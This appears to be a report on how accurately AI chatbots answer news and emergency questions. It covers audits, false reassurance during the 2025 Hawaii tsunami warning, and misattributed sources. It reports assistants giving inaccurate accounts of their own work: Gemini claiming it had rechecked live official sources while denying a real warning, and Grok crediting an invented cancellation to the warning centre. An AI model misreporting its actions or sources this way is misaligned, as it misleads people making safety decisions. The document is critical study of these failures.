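*Introducing NewsBench*, a May 2026 study by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, tested four chatbots on 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and everyday consumer matters. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI judges, which agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. The remaining disagreement could change the results by several points or more.

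Forum AI's most quoted figure, that chatbots failed on 90% of election questions, counts political lean and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors. Nearly 36% of the election answers had a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors.

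Counting every answer with at least one error penalizes long answers. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, an answer with five statements has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has about a 33% chance. Many of the errors in Forum AI's finance answers were small, such as a share price off by a few dollars. In an emergency, a single wrong detail can be harmless, such as the time the fire started, or very serious, such as which road is still open.

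NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests only how chatbots respond to false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, picks ten claims and asks about each with a neutral prompt, a prompt that assumes the claim is true, and a prompt written as if by someone trying to produce misinformation. Each chatbot gets only 30 prompts, so one answer changes its score by more than three percentage points. A third of the prompts are hostile, but someone asking about smoke over the town is not trying to make the assistant lie, so NewsGuard's error rates are probably too high for that person.

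In August 2025, ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over that year, the share of prompts they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero. Chatbots had gained web search and, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), had lost much of their earlier caution about news. NewsGuard classifies every answer as a debunking, a non-response or misinformation, so debunkings must have risen too, from 51% to 65%. Overall, the chatbots got worse if a false answer does much more harm than no answer, as it often does in a fire or flood.

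NewsGuard's failure rate also depends on whether non-responses count as failures. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) count 94 false answers and 38 non-responses among 330 answers from June 2025. The rate is 28% for false answers alone and 40% with non-responses included. An assistant that told the man at work that nothing was confirmed yet could have been counted as failing under the broader measure.

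NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a gentler test, with no hostile prompts, that NPR and NewsGuard ran in mid-July. They asked one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time, and let them pass unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. Many more people read these summaries than use chatbots for news, so they may be the bigger concern.

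| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Details from same-day BBC stories, with options | Wrong option | 4–31%, by model |
| Suzgun and colleagues, April 2026 | The same kind, without options | Wrong answer or no answer | 29–30% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | News, policy and consumer questions | Any factual error | About 30% |
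| Talbot and Olson, June 2025 | False claims, a third of prompts hostile | Repeating the claim or not answering | 40% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims on topics in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| NPR, July 2026 | False claims, neutral and leading prompts | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% |

Two audits can rank the same chatbots in opposite order. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and ChatGPT 40%, as The Decoder reported. In Forum AI's study nine months later, ChatGPT made factual errors in 9% of answers and Claude in 41%. The companies had changed their models in between, but the tests also measure different things, and a chatbot can be good at rejecting rumours and still get dates and figures wrong. An assistant for emergencies should do both well, and neither ranking helps much in finding one that does.

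### Fires, fuel queues and an earthquake

Very few tests cover local emergencies. None of these audits was designed to test assistants on a power cut, water notice or fuel shortage in a particular town while it was happening. The closest evidence comes from British fact-checkers and a small study of one earthquake.

In February 2026 the fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about online claims just before it published its own findings on them. Its reporters wrote neutral questions that a reader might ask. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact didn't say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. It had also chosen claims that were already misleading people.

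Several errors would matter in an emergency. Grok and two Gemini models identified a video of a gas explosion in Russia as a large fire in Belfast. Grok and ChatGPT said footage of a fire in Glasgow was from Tel Aviv. Grok also said a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people leaving Crimea because of fuel shortages. Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact had published its check. Someone who got that answer about a fire nearby might ignore a real warning.

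OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the versions sold to developers, which differ from the consumer apps. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to posts instead of the images or videos, which probably made the task harder. Google said that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. These objections are fair, but Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were already online, so the retest can't show how the website would have answered on the day each claim appeared.

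In *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, Stanley, Wardle and McBride tested ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI summaries on a magnitude 4.7 earthquake near Malibu, California, on 12 September 2024. When they gave the magnitude, place and date, the tools returned accurate details of the time, depth and shaking. These details came mainly from news organisations and from automated reports that used US Geological Survey data.

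The researchers then asked what people could learn from "the Malibu earthquake", without giving a date or magnitude. ChatGPT described a magnitude 6.8 earthquake on 15 March 2024 that had damaged Malibu Pier and many homes, but no such earthquake had happened. ChatGPT had apparently drawn on a news-style article that was probably AI-generated. Claude replied that it didn't have enough information.

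The test covered one earthquake, with three prompts and four tools. ChatGPT's answer mentioned the Palisades fire of January 2025, so the researchers must have asked months after the earthquake, and the results give no evidence about the first hour. They do suggest that precise wording matters a good deal, but a person who has just felt the ground shake won't know the magnitude. The tools did best on general safety advice, giving highly accurate and mostly thorough instructions for dealing with an earthquake, though these didn't account for the user's location.

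### Newer models and later tests

All the companies in the Stanford audit have since released newer models than the ones it tested, so the individual scores are out of date. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the audit began, and Forum AI cited GPT-5.5 in May. Google had released Gemini 3.6 Flash by the autumn, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September. The main cause of error may change more slowly, because a better model still can't report what its search fails to find.

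Later tests suggest that assistants have improved on some kinds of question but little on others. From mid-July 2026, Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek the same 22 factual questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the assistants were usually right, but that some answers changed from one day to the next. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the assistants gave current and outdated answers in the same confident tone. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* describes an informal test that month in which Claude named the previous year's iPhone as the newest, even with search on.

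UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that Forum AI tested eight chatbots shortly before the US midterms in November and found a factual error in nearly 40% of their answers. The rate was slightly higher than in May, but Forum AI had doubled the number of chatbots, so the rise isn't good evidence that chatbots became less accurate. Questions about how to vote produced more errors than questions about candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, gave election day as the deadline for requesting a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, but the deadline was a week earlier. Like voting rules, evacuation orders and boil-water notices consist largely of deadlines, places and instructions.

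The same article describes a NewsGuard test that comes closer to a breaking emergency. In late October a fake video accused a Texas politician of sexual misconduct. Google's AI summaries, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot at first repeated the accusation, but cited fact-checkers instead after the video had been widely debunked. Microsoft said the situation had been developing quickly and reliable information had been lacking. An assistant could repeat a false rumour about an explosion at a town's substation for much longer, because national fact-checkers are unlikely to look into it.

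## When an assistant says that nothing is wrong

An assistant can give false reassurance without inventing anything. It may find no report of an emergency and answer that there isn't one, or it may repeat a genuine all-clear from the wrong day or for the wrong stretch of coast. Either answer gives the user little reason to look further.

### How the error arises

"No outages are reported on Mill Lane" and "there is no outage on Mill Lane" look similar, but at 18:50 only the first is true. An assistant can turn the first into the second when it condenses what it found, and a hurried reader can do the same even if the assistant words its answer carefully. The chatbot of Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, made a harmless error of this kind in 2025. When the news site CalMatters asked it about job openings at the agency, it replied that there weren't any, although the state's jobs website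 listed two.

An old "all clear" can mislead more than a search with no results, because it looks like direct evidence of safety. *All Clear* (2025), a Hawaiʻi Emergency Management Agency news release from the morning after a tsunami warning, states that no tsunami risk to the state remains. The release is dated 30 July, but the web page around it is dated 4 August. Its opening sentence refers only to a threat raised "during the evening", so a short extract without the date could refer to any evening. During the next tsunami warning, a search for whether Hawaii is safe could easily return this official and relevant page, even though its all clear would not apply that day.

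In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) argues that authorities should digitally sign the all clear and communicate it as deliberately as the warning. A signature would help show who issued a notice, but an assistant would still have to work out whether the notice applied to the present danger.

A notice can also be current but apply to a different place. Early on 30 July 2025, a single National Weather Service bulletin cancelled the tsunami advisory for the southern end of the California coast but kept an advisory in force for most of the rest and a warning near the Oregon border. An advisory means danger to people in or very near the water, while a warning means that widespread coastal flooding is possible. An assistant that reported the California cancellation without saying where it applied would have falsely reassured the people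 in most danger.

The bulletin also directed readers in places such as Hawaii to a different warning centre. Many of the bulletins from that night are now labelled as outdated, but the label doesn't help if the assistant is using a copy saved before the Weather Service added it.

### How much an empty search should reassure anyone

The value of an empty search depends on how likely it was to find a real event. Let *p* be the probability of the event before the search, and *r* the chance that a report of a real event would already be findable. Assume for now that there are no false reports, so a search never finds an event that isn't happening. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability of the event after an empty search:

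*P*(event | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.2. Out of 100 such questions, 30 concern a real event, and the search finds 6 of those and misses 24. It also finds nothing in the 70 cases where nothing has happened. So 24 of the 94 empty searches, or about 26%, involve a real event, which is only slightly below the original 30%. If *r* is 0.95, the search misses 1.5 real events per 100 questions on average, and the probability of a real event after an empty search falls to about 2%.

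| Probability before the search | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 26% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 67% | 17% |

On Mill Lane, *r* is zero at 18:50 because nothing the assistant can search mentions the fault yet, so an empty search gives no information. By 20:00, a map entry, a notice and a news article are online, and an empty search would be much better evidence that the power is on, though the assistant might use the same words both times.

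An empty search lowers a 30% probability to below the earlier warning threshold of about 5% only if *r* is above about 88%. Assistants don't normally tell users anything about *r*, and it is hard to estimate because it depends on every delay between the event and the answer, and on whether the software searched properly.

The starting probability is also easy to get wrong. Most people who ask whether there is a fire nearby do so because they have smelled smoke, heard sirens or failed to reach a relative. If the question doesn't mention this, the assistant may treat it as idle curiosity and start from a *p* that is far too low. A user can get a much better answer by saying why they are asking.

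The assumption about false reports matters less. If a false report turned up in 10% of the cases where nothing was happening, the 26% in the example would rise to 28%, because silence would be slightly less common in those cases. The formula does not cover a search that returns an old all clear. A reader or a model that takes the notice as current will be far more confident that nothing is wrong than silence would justify.

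### The tsunami warning of 29 July 2025

The best-documented case of false reassurance from an assistant followed a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. The bulletins of the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), which issues Hawaii's tsunami warnings, give a minute-by-minute official account.

| Hawaii time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 1:25 pm | The earthquake struck |
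| 1:33 pm | The center issued a tsunami watch for Hawaii |
| 2:43 pm | It raised the watch to a warning and urged immediate action |
| 3:23 pm | The center cancelled the warning, according to Grok |
| 3:51 pm | The center's next bulletin said the warning continued |
| 7:17 pm | Estimated arrival of the first wave |
| 8:00 pm | A bulletin said that waves were reaching Hawaii |
| 10:38 pm | The center replaced the warning with an advisory |

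The false cancellation appeared that evening, when Grok told users on X that the center had called off the warning at 3:23 pm because data showed no significant waves. It also said "Hawaii is safe", according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*. The center's consecutively numbered bulletins show that it issued none between 2:43 and 3:51 pm. Grok also said there had been no impacts, but nobody could have known that at 3:23 pm, almost four hours before the first wave was due.

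Four minutes after posting the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Correct information was therefore available to it, so late publication alone can't explain the error. Grok may have mixed in a notice about another place or an earlier tsunami, or it may have made up the cancellation. X didn't respond to questions, so the cause is unknown. Two people who asked Grok minutes apart could have got opposite advice about whether to leave the coast.

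The highest wave in the center's bulletins measured 5.7 feet above normal sea level at Kahului, on Maui, shortly after 8 pm. Steven Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, wrote that flooding was minimal and that there were no reports of casualties or major damage. The false cancellation apparently hurt nobody because the waves were modest. A person who believed it and went back to a north-facing harbour in the early evening could have been there when the waves arrived.

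Users also complained that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, gave inaccurate information about official warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic called a summary "dangerously wrong", but had added "+ai" to the search to make it appear, so Google may not have shown a summary to people who searched normally. The complaints don't establish how many people saw a wrong summary.

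Google's spokesman, Ned Adriance, replied that Search updates quickly and automatically as new material appears, and that it was now showing a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami. He described what people saw later and didn't address whether the earlier summaries were wrong. Two months earlier, Google had said that its summaries had to meet an even higher standard of sourcing on high-stakes subjects. An alert panel is probably the better remedy for a tsunami, because it can show an official warning without a model rewriting it. It wouldn't help with Mill Lane, because no authority will issue an alert there.

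People also had good reason to ask an assistant whether the warning was real. Beaty describes AI-generated videos of enormous waves that spread within minutes of the alerts, many drawing millions of views. *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (Chopra, Dubey and Pestre, 2025) had reported the month before that asking Grok whether a post is true was already a habit on X. If an assistant denies a genuine alert, someone who asked it to check is worse off than someone who received the alert and never asked.

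### Two single accounts of Gemini

During the same tsunami, a subscriber to Google's paid Gemini service posted parts of a long argument with it. This is one person's unverified account, but it includes Gemini's replies at length. Gemini suggested checking the official site, tsunami.gov, and the subscriber found the warning there. Gemini then replied that it had rechecked live government sources, that no warning was in force, and that the subscriber was probably looking at a test message. It later called the earthquake and the warning a hoax.

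One of Gemini's arguments was that a magnitude 8.8 earthquake would be a top headline everywhere, and there were no such headlines. This is the silence formula with *r* close to 1, and it would have been sound if Gemini's search had been working. But *r* has to be the chance that this particular search finds a report, which can be close to zero even when every newspaper in the world has the story. An assistant that doesn't detect that its search has failed will deny the largest events most confidently, because those should have the most coverage. Something similar may have happened when ChatGPT denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

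Gemini's claim to have checked the official site is also worrying. It may have read an old copy of the page or never opened it, and the subscriber couldn't tell which. The free version of Gemini confirmed the earthquake when the subscriber tried it. About an hour later the paid version said the earthquake was real, but when the subscriber asked why it had been wrong, it called the earthquake a hoax again.

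In the other account, *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray*, a journalist at the New Mexico public radio station KSFR describes a flight to Dallas-Fort Worth that landed in Memphis because of a thunderstorm in June 2026. A passenger asked Gemini whether there was a ground stop (an order that holds flights on the ground) at Dallas. Gemini answered that there was none "according to the latest information". The journalist searched for the same thing, scrolled past the AI results and found on a Federal Aviation Administration page that all flights in and out had stopped.

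The passenger had strong evidence of a problem before he asked, because the storm had just diverted his plane to another city. If he put the chance of a ground stop at 80%, even a very good search that found nothing should have lowered that only to about 17%. An official page with the answer was already online, unlike in the Mill Lane case at 18:50. Gemini either missed the page or used an older version of it. The mistake did the passenger little harm, but the same mistake about a closed mountain road could do much more.

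Published cases of an assistant denying a local power cut are hard to find, but such denials may not be rare. A false answer about forty houses is unlikely to interest a journalist, and someone whose power is out already knows it is wrong. But it could mislead people asking from elsewhere, like the man with a father on Mill Lane.

### California's wildfire chatbot

An official chatbot should have an advantage over a general assistant because its agency controls the pages it draws on. In May 2025, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025) promised quick, reliable answers and "near-real-time emergency information" from Cal Fire's new chatbot, Ask CAL FIRE. When CalMatters tested the chatbot over the following weeks, it correctly listed the active fires but did much worse on details that people near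 a fire would need.

When CalMatters asked whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained, the chatbot said the latest figure, as of 10 June, was 50%. That figure was six days old, and crews had since contained 85% of the fire. The error overstated the danger, but the same delay would understate the danger from a fire that had broken through its containment lines since the last update. The chatbot did give the date, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem.

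The Cal Fire chatbot couldn't provide evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes said it didn't know. The R Street Institute's *Cal Fire’s ‘innovation theater’ creates a chatbot safety risk* points out that the chatbot failed on evacuation orders and containment, the two things Californians most need reliable information about every fire season. That is a fair judgement of the first month, although Cal Fire was still improving the tool and asked the public to be patient.

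The answer Cal Fire wants its chatbot to give could also mislead people. Issac Sanchez, a Cal Fire communications official, told CalMatters that if a fire had no evacuation orders, the chatbot should answer that "there doesn't appear to be any evacuations associated with this incident". That would be safe only if the chatbot had a live link to every authority that can issue an order, but it answers from just two websites, Cal Fire's own and its preparedness site. If a sheriff ordered an evacuation at 14:00 and the order reached Cal Fire's site at 14:20, the state agency's chatbot would give false reassurance for twenty minutes. A safer answer would say that Cal Fire's site listed no orders at a stated time, and would link to the sheriff's page.

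### When an assistant should decline to answer

Besides "danger" and "no danger", an assistant can answer that nothing is confirmed and tell the user where to check. This takes the user time, so it isn't the best answer to every question.

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, false reassurance does 20, and an unconfirmed answer always does 0.5. Using the two probabilities above, the expected harm of each answer after an empty search is as follows.

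| Answer | Probability of danger 26% | Probability of danger 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "There is no danger" | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| "There is danger" | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| "Nothing is confirmed; check here" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, the unconfirmed answer is best whenever the probability is between 2.5% and 50%. Below 2.5%, that answer wastes people's time, and above 50%, the assistant should warn them. The limits depend on invented figures, but the range will be wide whenever false reassurance is much worse than a false alarm and checking elsewhere is quick.

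Checking isn't always quick, though. If the user has nowhere else to look, or takes "I don't know" to mean that there is nothing to worry about, declining can do nearly as much harm as a false all clear. What the assistant says when it declines therefore matters a great deal. It would take the man at work perhaps two minutes to ring the utility or his father, but if the assistant only apologizes, he could end up waiting for a news article.

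Ask CAL FIRE also gave unhelpful non-answers. It listed emergency supplies when CalMatters asked about an "evacuation kit", but not when the question used the words "go bag", "wildfire ready kit" or "fire preparedness kit". Instead, it sent the user to the preparedness website, sometimes after saying that it wasn't sure. That website already contained the list and two of the three phrases. Declining is useful when the facts are missing, but here the chatbot had failed to match a question to its own material.

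General assistants have tended to err the other way. The Tow Center found that they were bad at declining questions they couldn't answer, as Chopra and colleagues reported. The chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had stopped declining altogether. Declining is difficult partly because a model has to recognise when its answer is unreliable. *AI mistakes burden public sector workers* (정, 2026) cites a South Korean government-backed institute's finding that major models recognised their own false statements about the law only 64% of the time. Asking an assistant "are you sure?" is therefore a weak check. In the tsunami exchange with Gemini, it produced only firmer denials.

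Caution can also go too far. Businger argues that Hawaii's authorities overreacted to the tsunami, with hourly sirens across all of Oahu, early closures of schools and state offices, cancelled surgeries and gridlocked roads. He says that the islands' south shores had no discernible waves, and he worries that people will ignore the next warning. But the bulletins at the time said that all shores were at risk because tsunami waves wrap around islands, so an assistant that told south-shore residents to stay put that afternoon would have been right only in hindsight.

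A useful test of an assistant has to count unnecessary warnings as well as missed dangers, since a model could avoid all false reassurance by telling everyone to flee. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) counts both by comparing models' guidance with real National Weather Service alerts. Weather suits this test because archived alerts show what the official advice was at each minute. A similar test for power cuts would be harder to build because researchers would have to collect records from many separate utilities.

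### Whether people act on these answers

There is little direct evidence on how often people act differently in an emergency because an assistant told them nothing was wrong. The closest case is the passenger in Memphis. When a flight attendant announced the ground stop, he muttered that this wasn't the information he was getting, and the journalist beside him thought he trusted Gemini more than the crew. The episode is evidence of what he believed, but he had nothing to decide at that moment, so it doesn't show how he would have acted.

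People rely on assistants when their safety is at stake. Digital Trends' *Three hikers trusted Gemini to plan a hike* describes a rescue on Mount Shasta in California, where the sheriff's office said that Gemini had advised three novices to take far less food and water than they needed. They also reached the summit at about 7 pm, seven hours after the recommended time to turn back, so the advice wasn't the only cause. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland* reports that a helicopter rescued two Lithuanian hikers in the Tatra Mountains on 4 July 2026, after they followed a shortcut from ChatGPT onto a traverse beyond their experience. Peterson's *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (2026) treats chatbots as the latest in a series of new technologies that have led to wilderness rescues.

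These cases are imperfect evidence about emergencies. Hikers plan their trips and have time to check a route with a ranger station, while someone asking about smoke may have only minutes. News reports also leave out everyone who followed an assistant's advice and came home safely, so they can't show how often the advice does harm.

Some people trust an assistant over the official handling their case. In June 2026 a Seoul firefighter told a complainant that items stored in a corridor were within the rules. The complainant insisted that ChatGPT had called them a punishable violation, and the firefighter spent hours after work showing that its answer was based on outdated regulations. This error was a false alarm, but the same trust would be more dangerous if a firefighter told people to leave and the assistant told them to stay.

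The most systematic evidence comes from medicine. Tangermann, in *Google’s AI Overviews Caught Giving Dangerous “Health” Advice*, cites an MIT study in which participants judged inaccurate AI answers to be valid and trustworthy and tended strongly to follow them, including by seeking medical care they didn't need. In an April 2025 University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds of those likely to look up symptoms online considered AI-generated results somewhat or very reliable. The size of the effect may be different in a fire, when people usually have less time but more outside cues, such as smoke or a siren, that can contradict an assistant's answer.

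The Gemini subscriber didn't believe the denials and kept checking other sources, and the people who complained about Grok had also noticed its mistakes. But anyone who believed the false cancellation had no reason to complain, so the complaints don't show how many people it misled.

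## When an answer credits the wrong source

When Grok told users that the Hawaii tsunami warning was over, it named the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center as its source, which probably made the claim easier to believe. Misattribution means crediting a claim to a source that did not make it, or citing a page that does not support it. Readers can check an answer in a minute or two if the citation is good. Misattribution wastes that time and can make a wrong answer look as if somebody has already checked it.

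### Four faults on Quarry Road

Suppose a wildfire is spreading, and at 14:00 a sheriff orders everyone on or east of Quarry Road to leave. At 14:20 a woman who lives on the road asks an assistant whether the order covers her house. The assistant wrongly tells her that it doesn't and cites a source, which she tries to check.

The linked page may not exist. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) describes Gemini giving addresses for articles that the Norwegian broadcaster NRK had never published. NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted articles without explanation. If the woman followed such a link, she would get an error page and wouldn't know whether the assistant had invented the address, the sheriff's website had crashed or the sheriff had withdrawn the order.

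An answer may cite a real page that doesn't support its claim. ChatGPT gave precise figures for China's exports, but a Swiss journalist couldn't find many of them on either page it cited. The woman might open the sheriff's genuine notice, recognise the badge at the top and stop there. To find the error, she would have to read down the list of streets and see her own. A citation like this is probably more dangerous than a dead link, because a hurried check seems to confirm the claim.

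An answer may credit the wrong organization. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed its main points to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The source of an evacuation order matters as much as its content, because only certain authorities can issue or lift one. If the assistant credits the sheriff with a blogger's guess that Quarry Road is safe, the woman has good reason to believe it. She can find the mistake only by searching for the sheriff's own notice or calling an office whose lines are probably busy.

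An assistant may also cite a copy instead of the original. According to CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Perplexity Pro did this for three of ten articles from the Texas Tribune, which had a partnership with Perplexity. A copy that is accurate at first can go out of date. If the sheriff extends the order at 14:40, the sheriff's page will change, but a news portal's copy of the first announcement may not.

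Copies can also make one report look like several. Perplexity credited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF with reports on the 2025 Myanmar earthquake that came almost entirely from news agencies. A reader who found the same agency text elsewhere might think two newsrooms had confirmed it. Still, a copy with a clear timestamp is better than nothing if the sheriff's website is down.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists 14 sourcing faults in five groups.

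| Group | Faults |
| --- | --- |
| Missing sources | No sources at all; key claims without a source |
| Unsuitable sources | Irrelevant; too many or too few; out of date; the wrong kind, such as satire; weak editorial control; partisan |
| Unsupportive sources | The page doesn't contain or support the claim |
| Sources that are hard to check | Behind a paywall, in another language or only a home page; invented |
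| Wrong credit | A false claim that an organisation has published nothing; naming an organisation without linking to its work; crediting an agency's report to the outlet that reprinted it |

Out-of-date sources are especially risky in an emergency. Copilot, for example, cited a 2006 BBC article to support its claim that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. The article was genuine, so a reader could have caught the error only by noticing the date.

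### The EBU and BBC study

The toolkit accompanied *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest tests of how assistants handle news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from real searches.

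271 journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They called an issue significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
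| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues, which raised the overall rate well above the 18% for the other three assistants together. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page. In 54%, it credited a broadcaster with phrases such as "according to" but gave no link or linked to another source. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. But the four were about equally accurate, with major accuracy problems in 18–22% of answers, so the main difference was that Gemini's answers were much harder to check.

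The question closest to a local emergency was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers had a significant issue. This was the second-highest rate of any question, even though the earthquake had happened about two months earlier.

The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their own material where possible. The EBU suspects that this led Gemini to name broadcasters it hadn't used, so 72% is probably too high for people who ask without such a request. Other features of the design probably made the results better than they would be in ordinary use. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test, and the organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, which made fast-moving stories less likely.

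### Journalists marking answers about their own work

The broadcasters had a stake in the result. They compete with assistants for audiences, and in their report they call for regulators to act and for public media to be easier to find. CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. The journalists were also judging how assistants had treated their own employers' reporting, and they may have been stricter than an outsider. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while its source had suggested he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE called the difference a very relevant nuance, but another marker might have accepted the answer.

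The organisers hid the assistants' names, gave the journalists written definitions and examples, and had project teams recheck every significant issue. Hiding the names should prevent favouritism between assistants, but the journalists could still have marked all of them too harshly, and the people who rechecked the marks also worked for the broadcasters. Nobody marked human-written summaries or ordinary search results by the same standard, so the study can't show how much worse assistants are than the alternatives.

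Some newsrooms may also have judged answers more strictly than others. DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports that DW, the German international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of answers. The BBC found them in 37%, although both asked the same core questions in English.

The objection weakens the 45% figure more than the findings on sourcing, because a journalist's loyalties make little difference to whether a link works or a page contains a number. A general grudge against assistants also can't explain why Gemini's rate of sourcing problems was three to five times the other assistants' rates.

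### How an assistant attaches the wrong source

An assistant usually retrieves far more pages than it cites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it retrieved about 43 links per question on average and cited about four. The model writes one answer from all the retrieved material and its training, so it can take an evacuation boundary from one page but cite another page about the same fire.

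The researchers broke the answers into single claims and compared each with the pages. The link straight after a claim supported it only 30–46% of the time. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% of claims matched a page that the search had returned but the answer never cited. At least 15–20% matched none of the pages, so they may have come from the model's training. These unmatched claims were also the least accurate. In ChatGPT's answers, they averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, against 3.47 for claims that the nearest link supported. AI models did the checking, but they agreed with human checkers 93% of the time on whether a page supported a claim.

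A model can invent links because it writes a web address one piece at a time, like any other text. If it doesn't copy the address exactly from a search result, it can produce one with the right website at the start and a plausible but false ending.

The wording of a question can lead an assistant to credit the wrong source. If Gemini named CBC because the question mentioned it, someone who asks "What does the sheriff say about Quarry Road?" could get an answer that credits the sheriff even if the information came from someone else's page.

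A model can also attribute a claim to a source that doesn't mention the subject. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the website, he hadn't. The same mistake with an evacuation order would turn "the sheriff's website doesn't mention Quarry Road" into "the sheriff says Quarry Road is safe", giving residents false reassurance in the sheriff's name.

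Sometimes the model calculates a figure itself. TRT Haber reports that in Full Fact's ten-week test, Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of people who reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 up to and including 1 August, but did not subtract the arrivals on 1 August itself. A reader who followed a link to the official statistics would find the numbers Gemini used, but not the 12,210 figure.

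Assistants often use a copy of an article because they can't access the original. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, for example, but ChatGPT cited a USA Today article that Yahoo News had republished.

### What has changed since March 2025

The Tow Center's test, which CJR published in March 2025, gives an earlier baseline. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose an extract from each article for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. They gave each extract to eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

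The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times. Licensing deals didn't guarantee better results. ChatGPT identified only one of ten extracts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one.

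Few people use assistants to find the source of an extract, and the researchers ran each query only once, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. But a resident who receives a screenshot of an evacuation notice may well do something similar, pasting its text into an assistant and asking who issued it.

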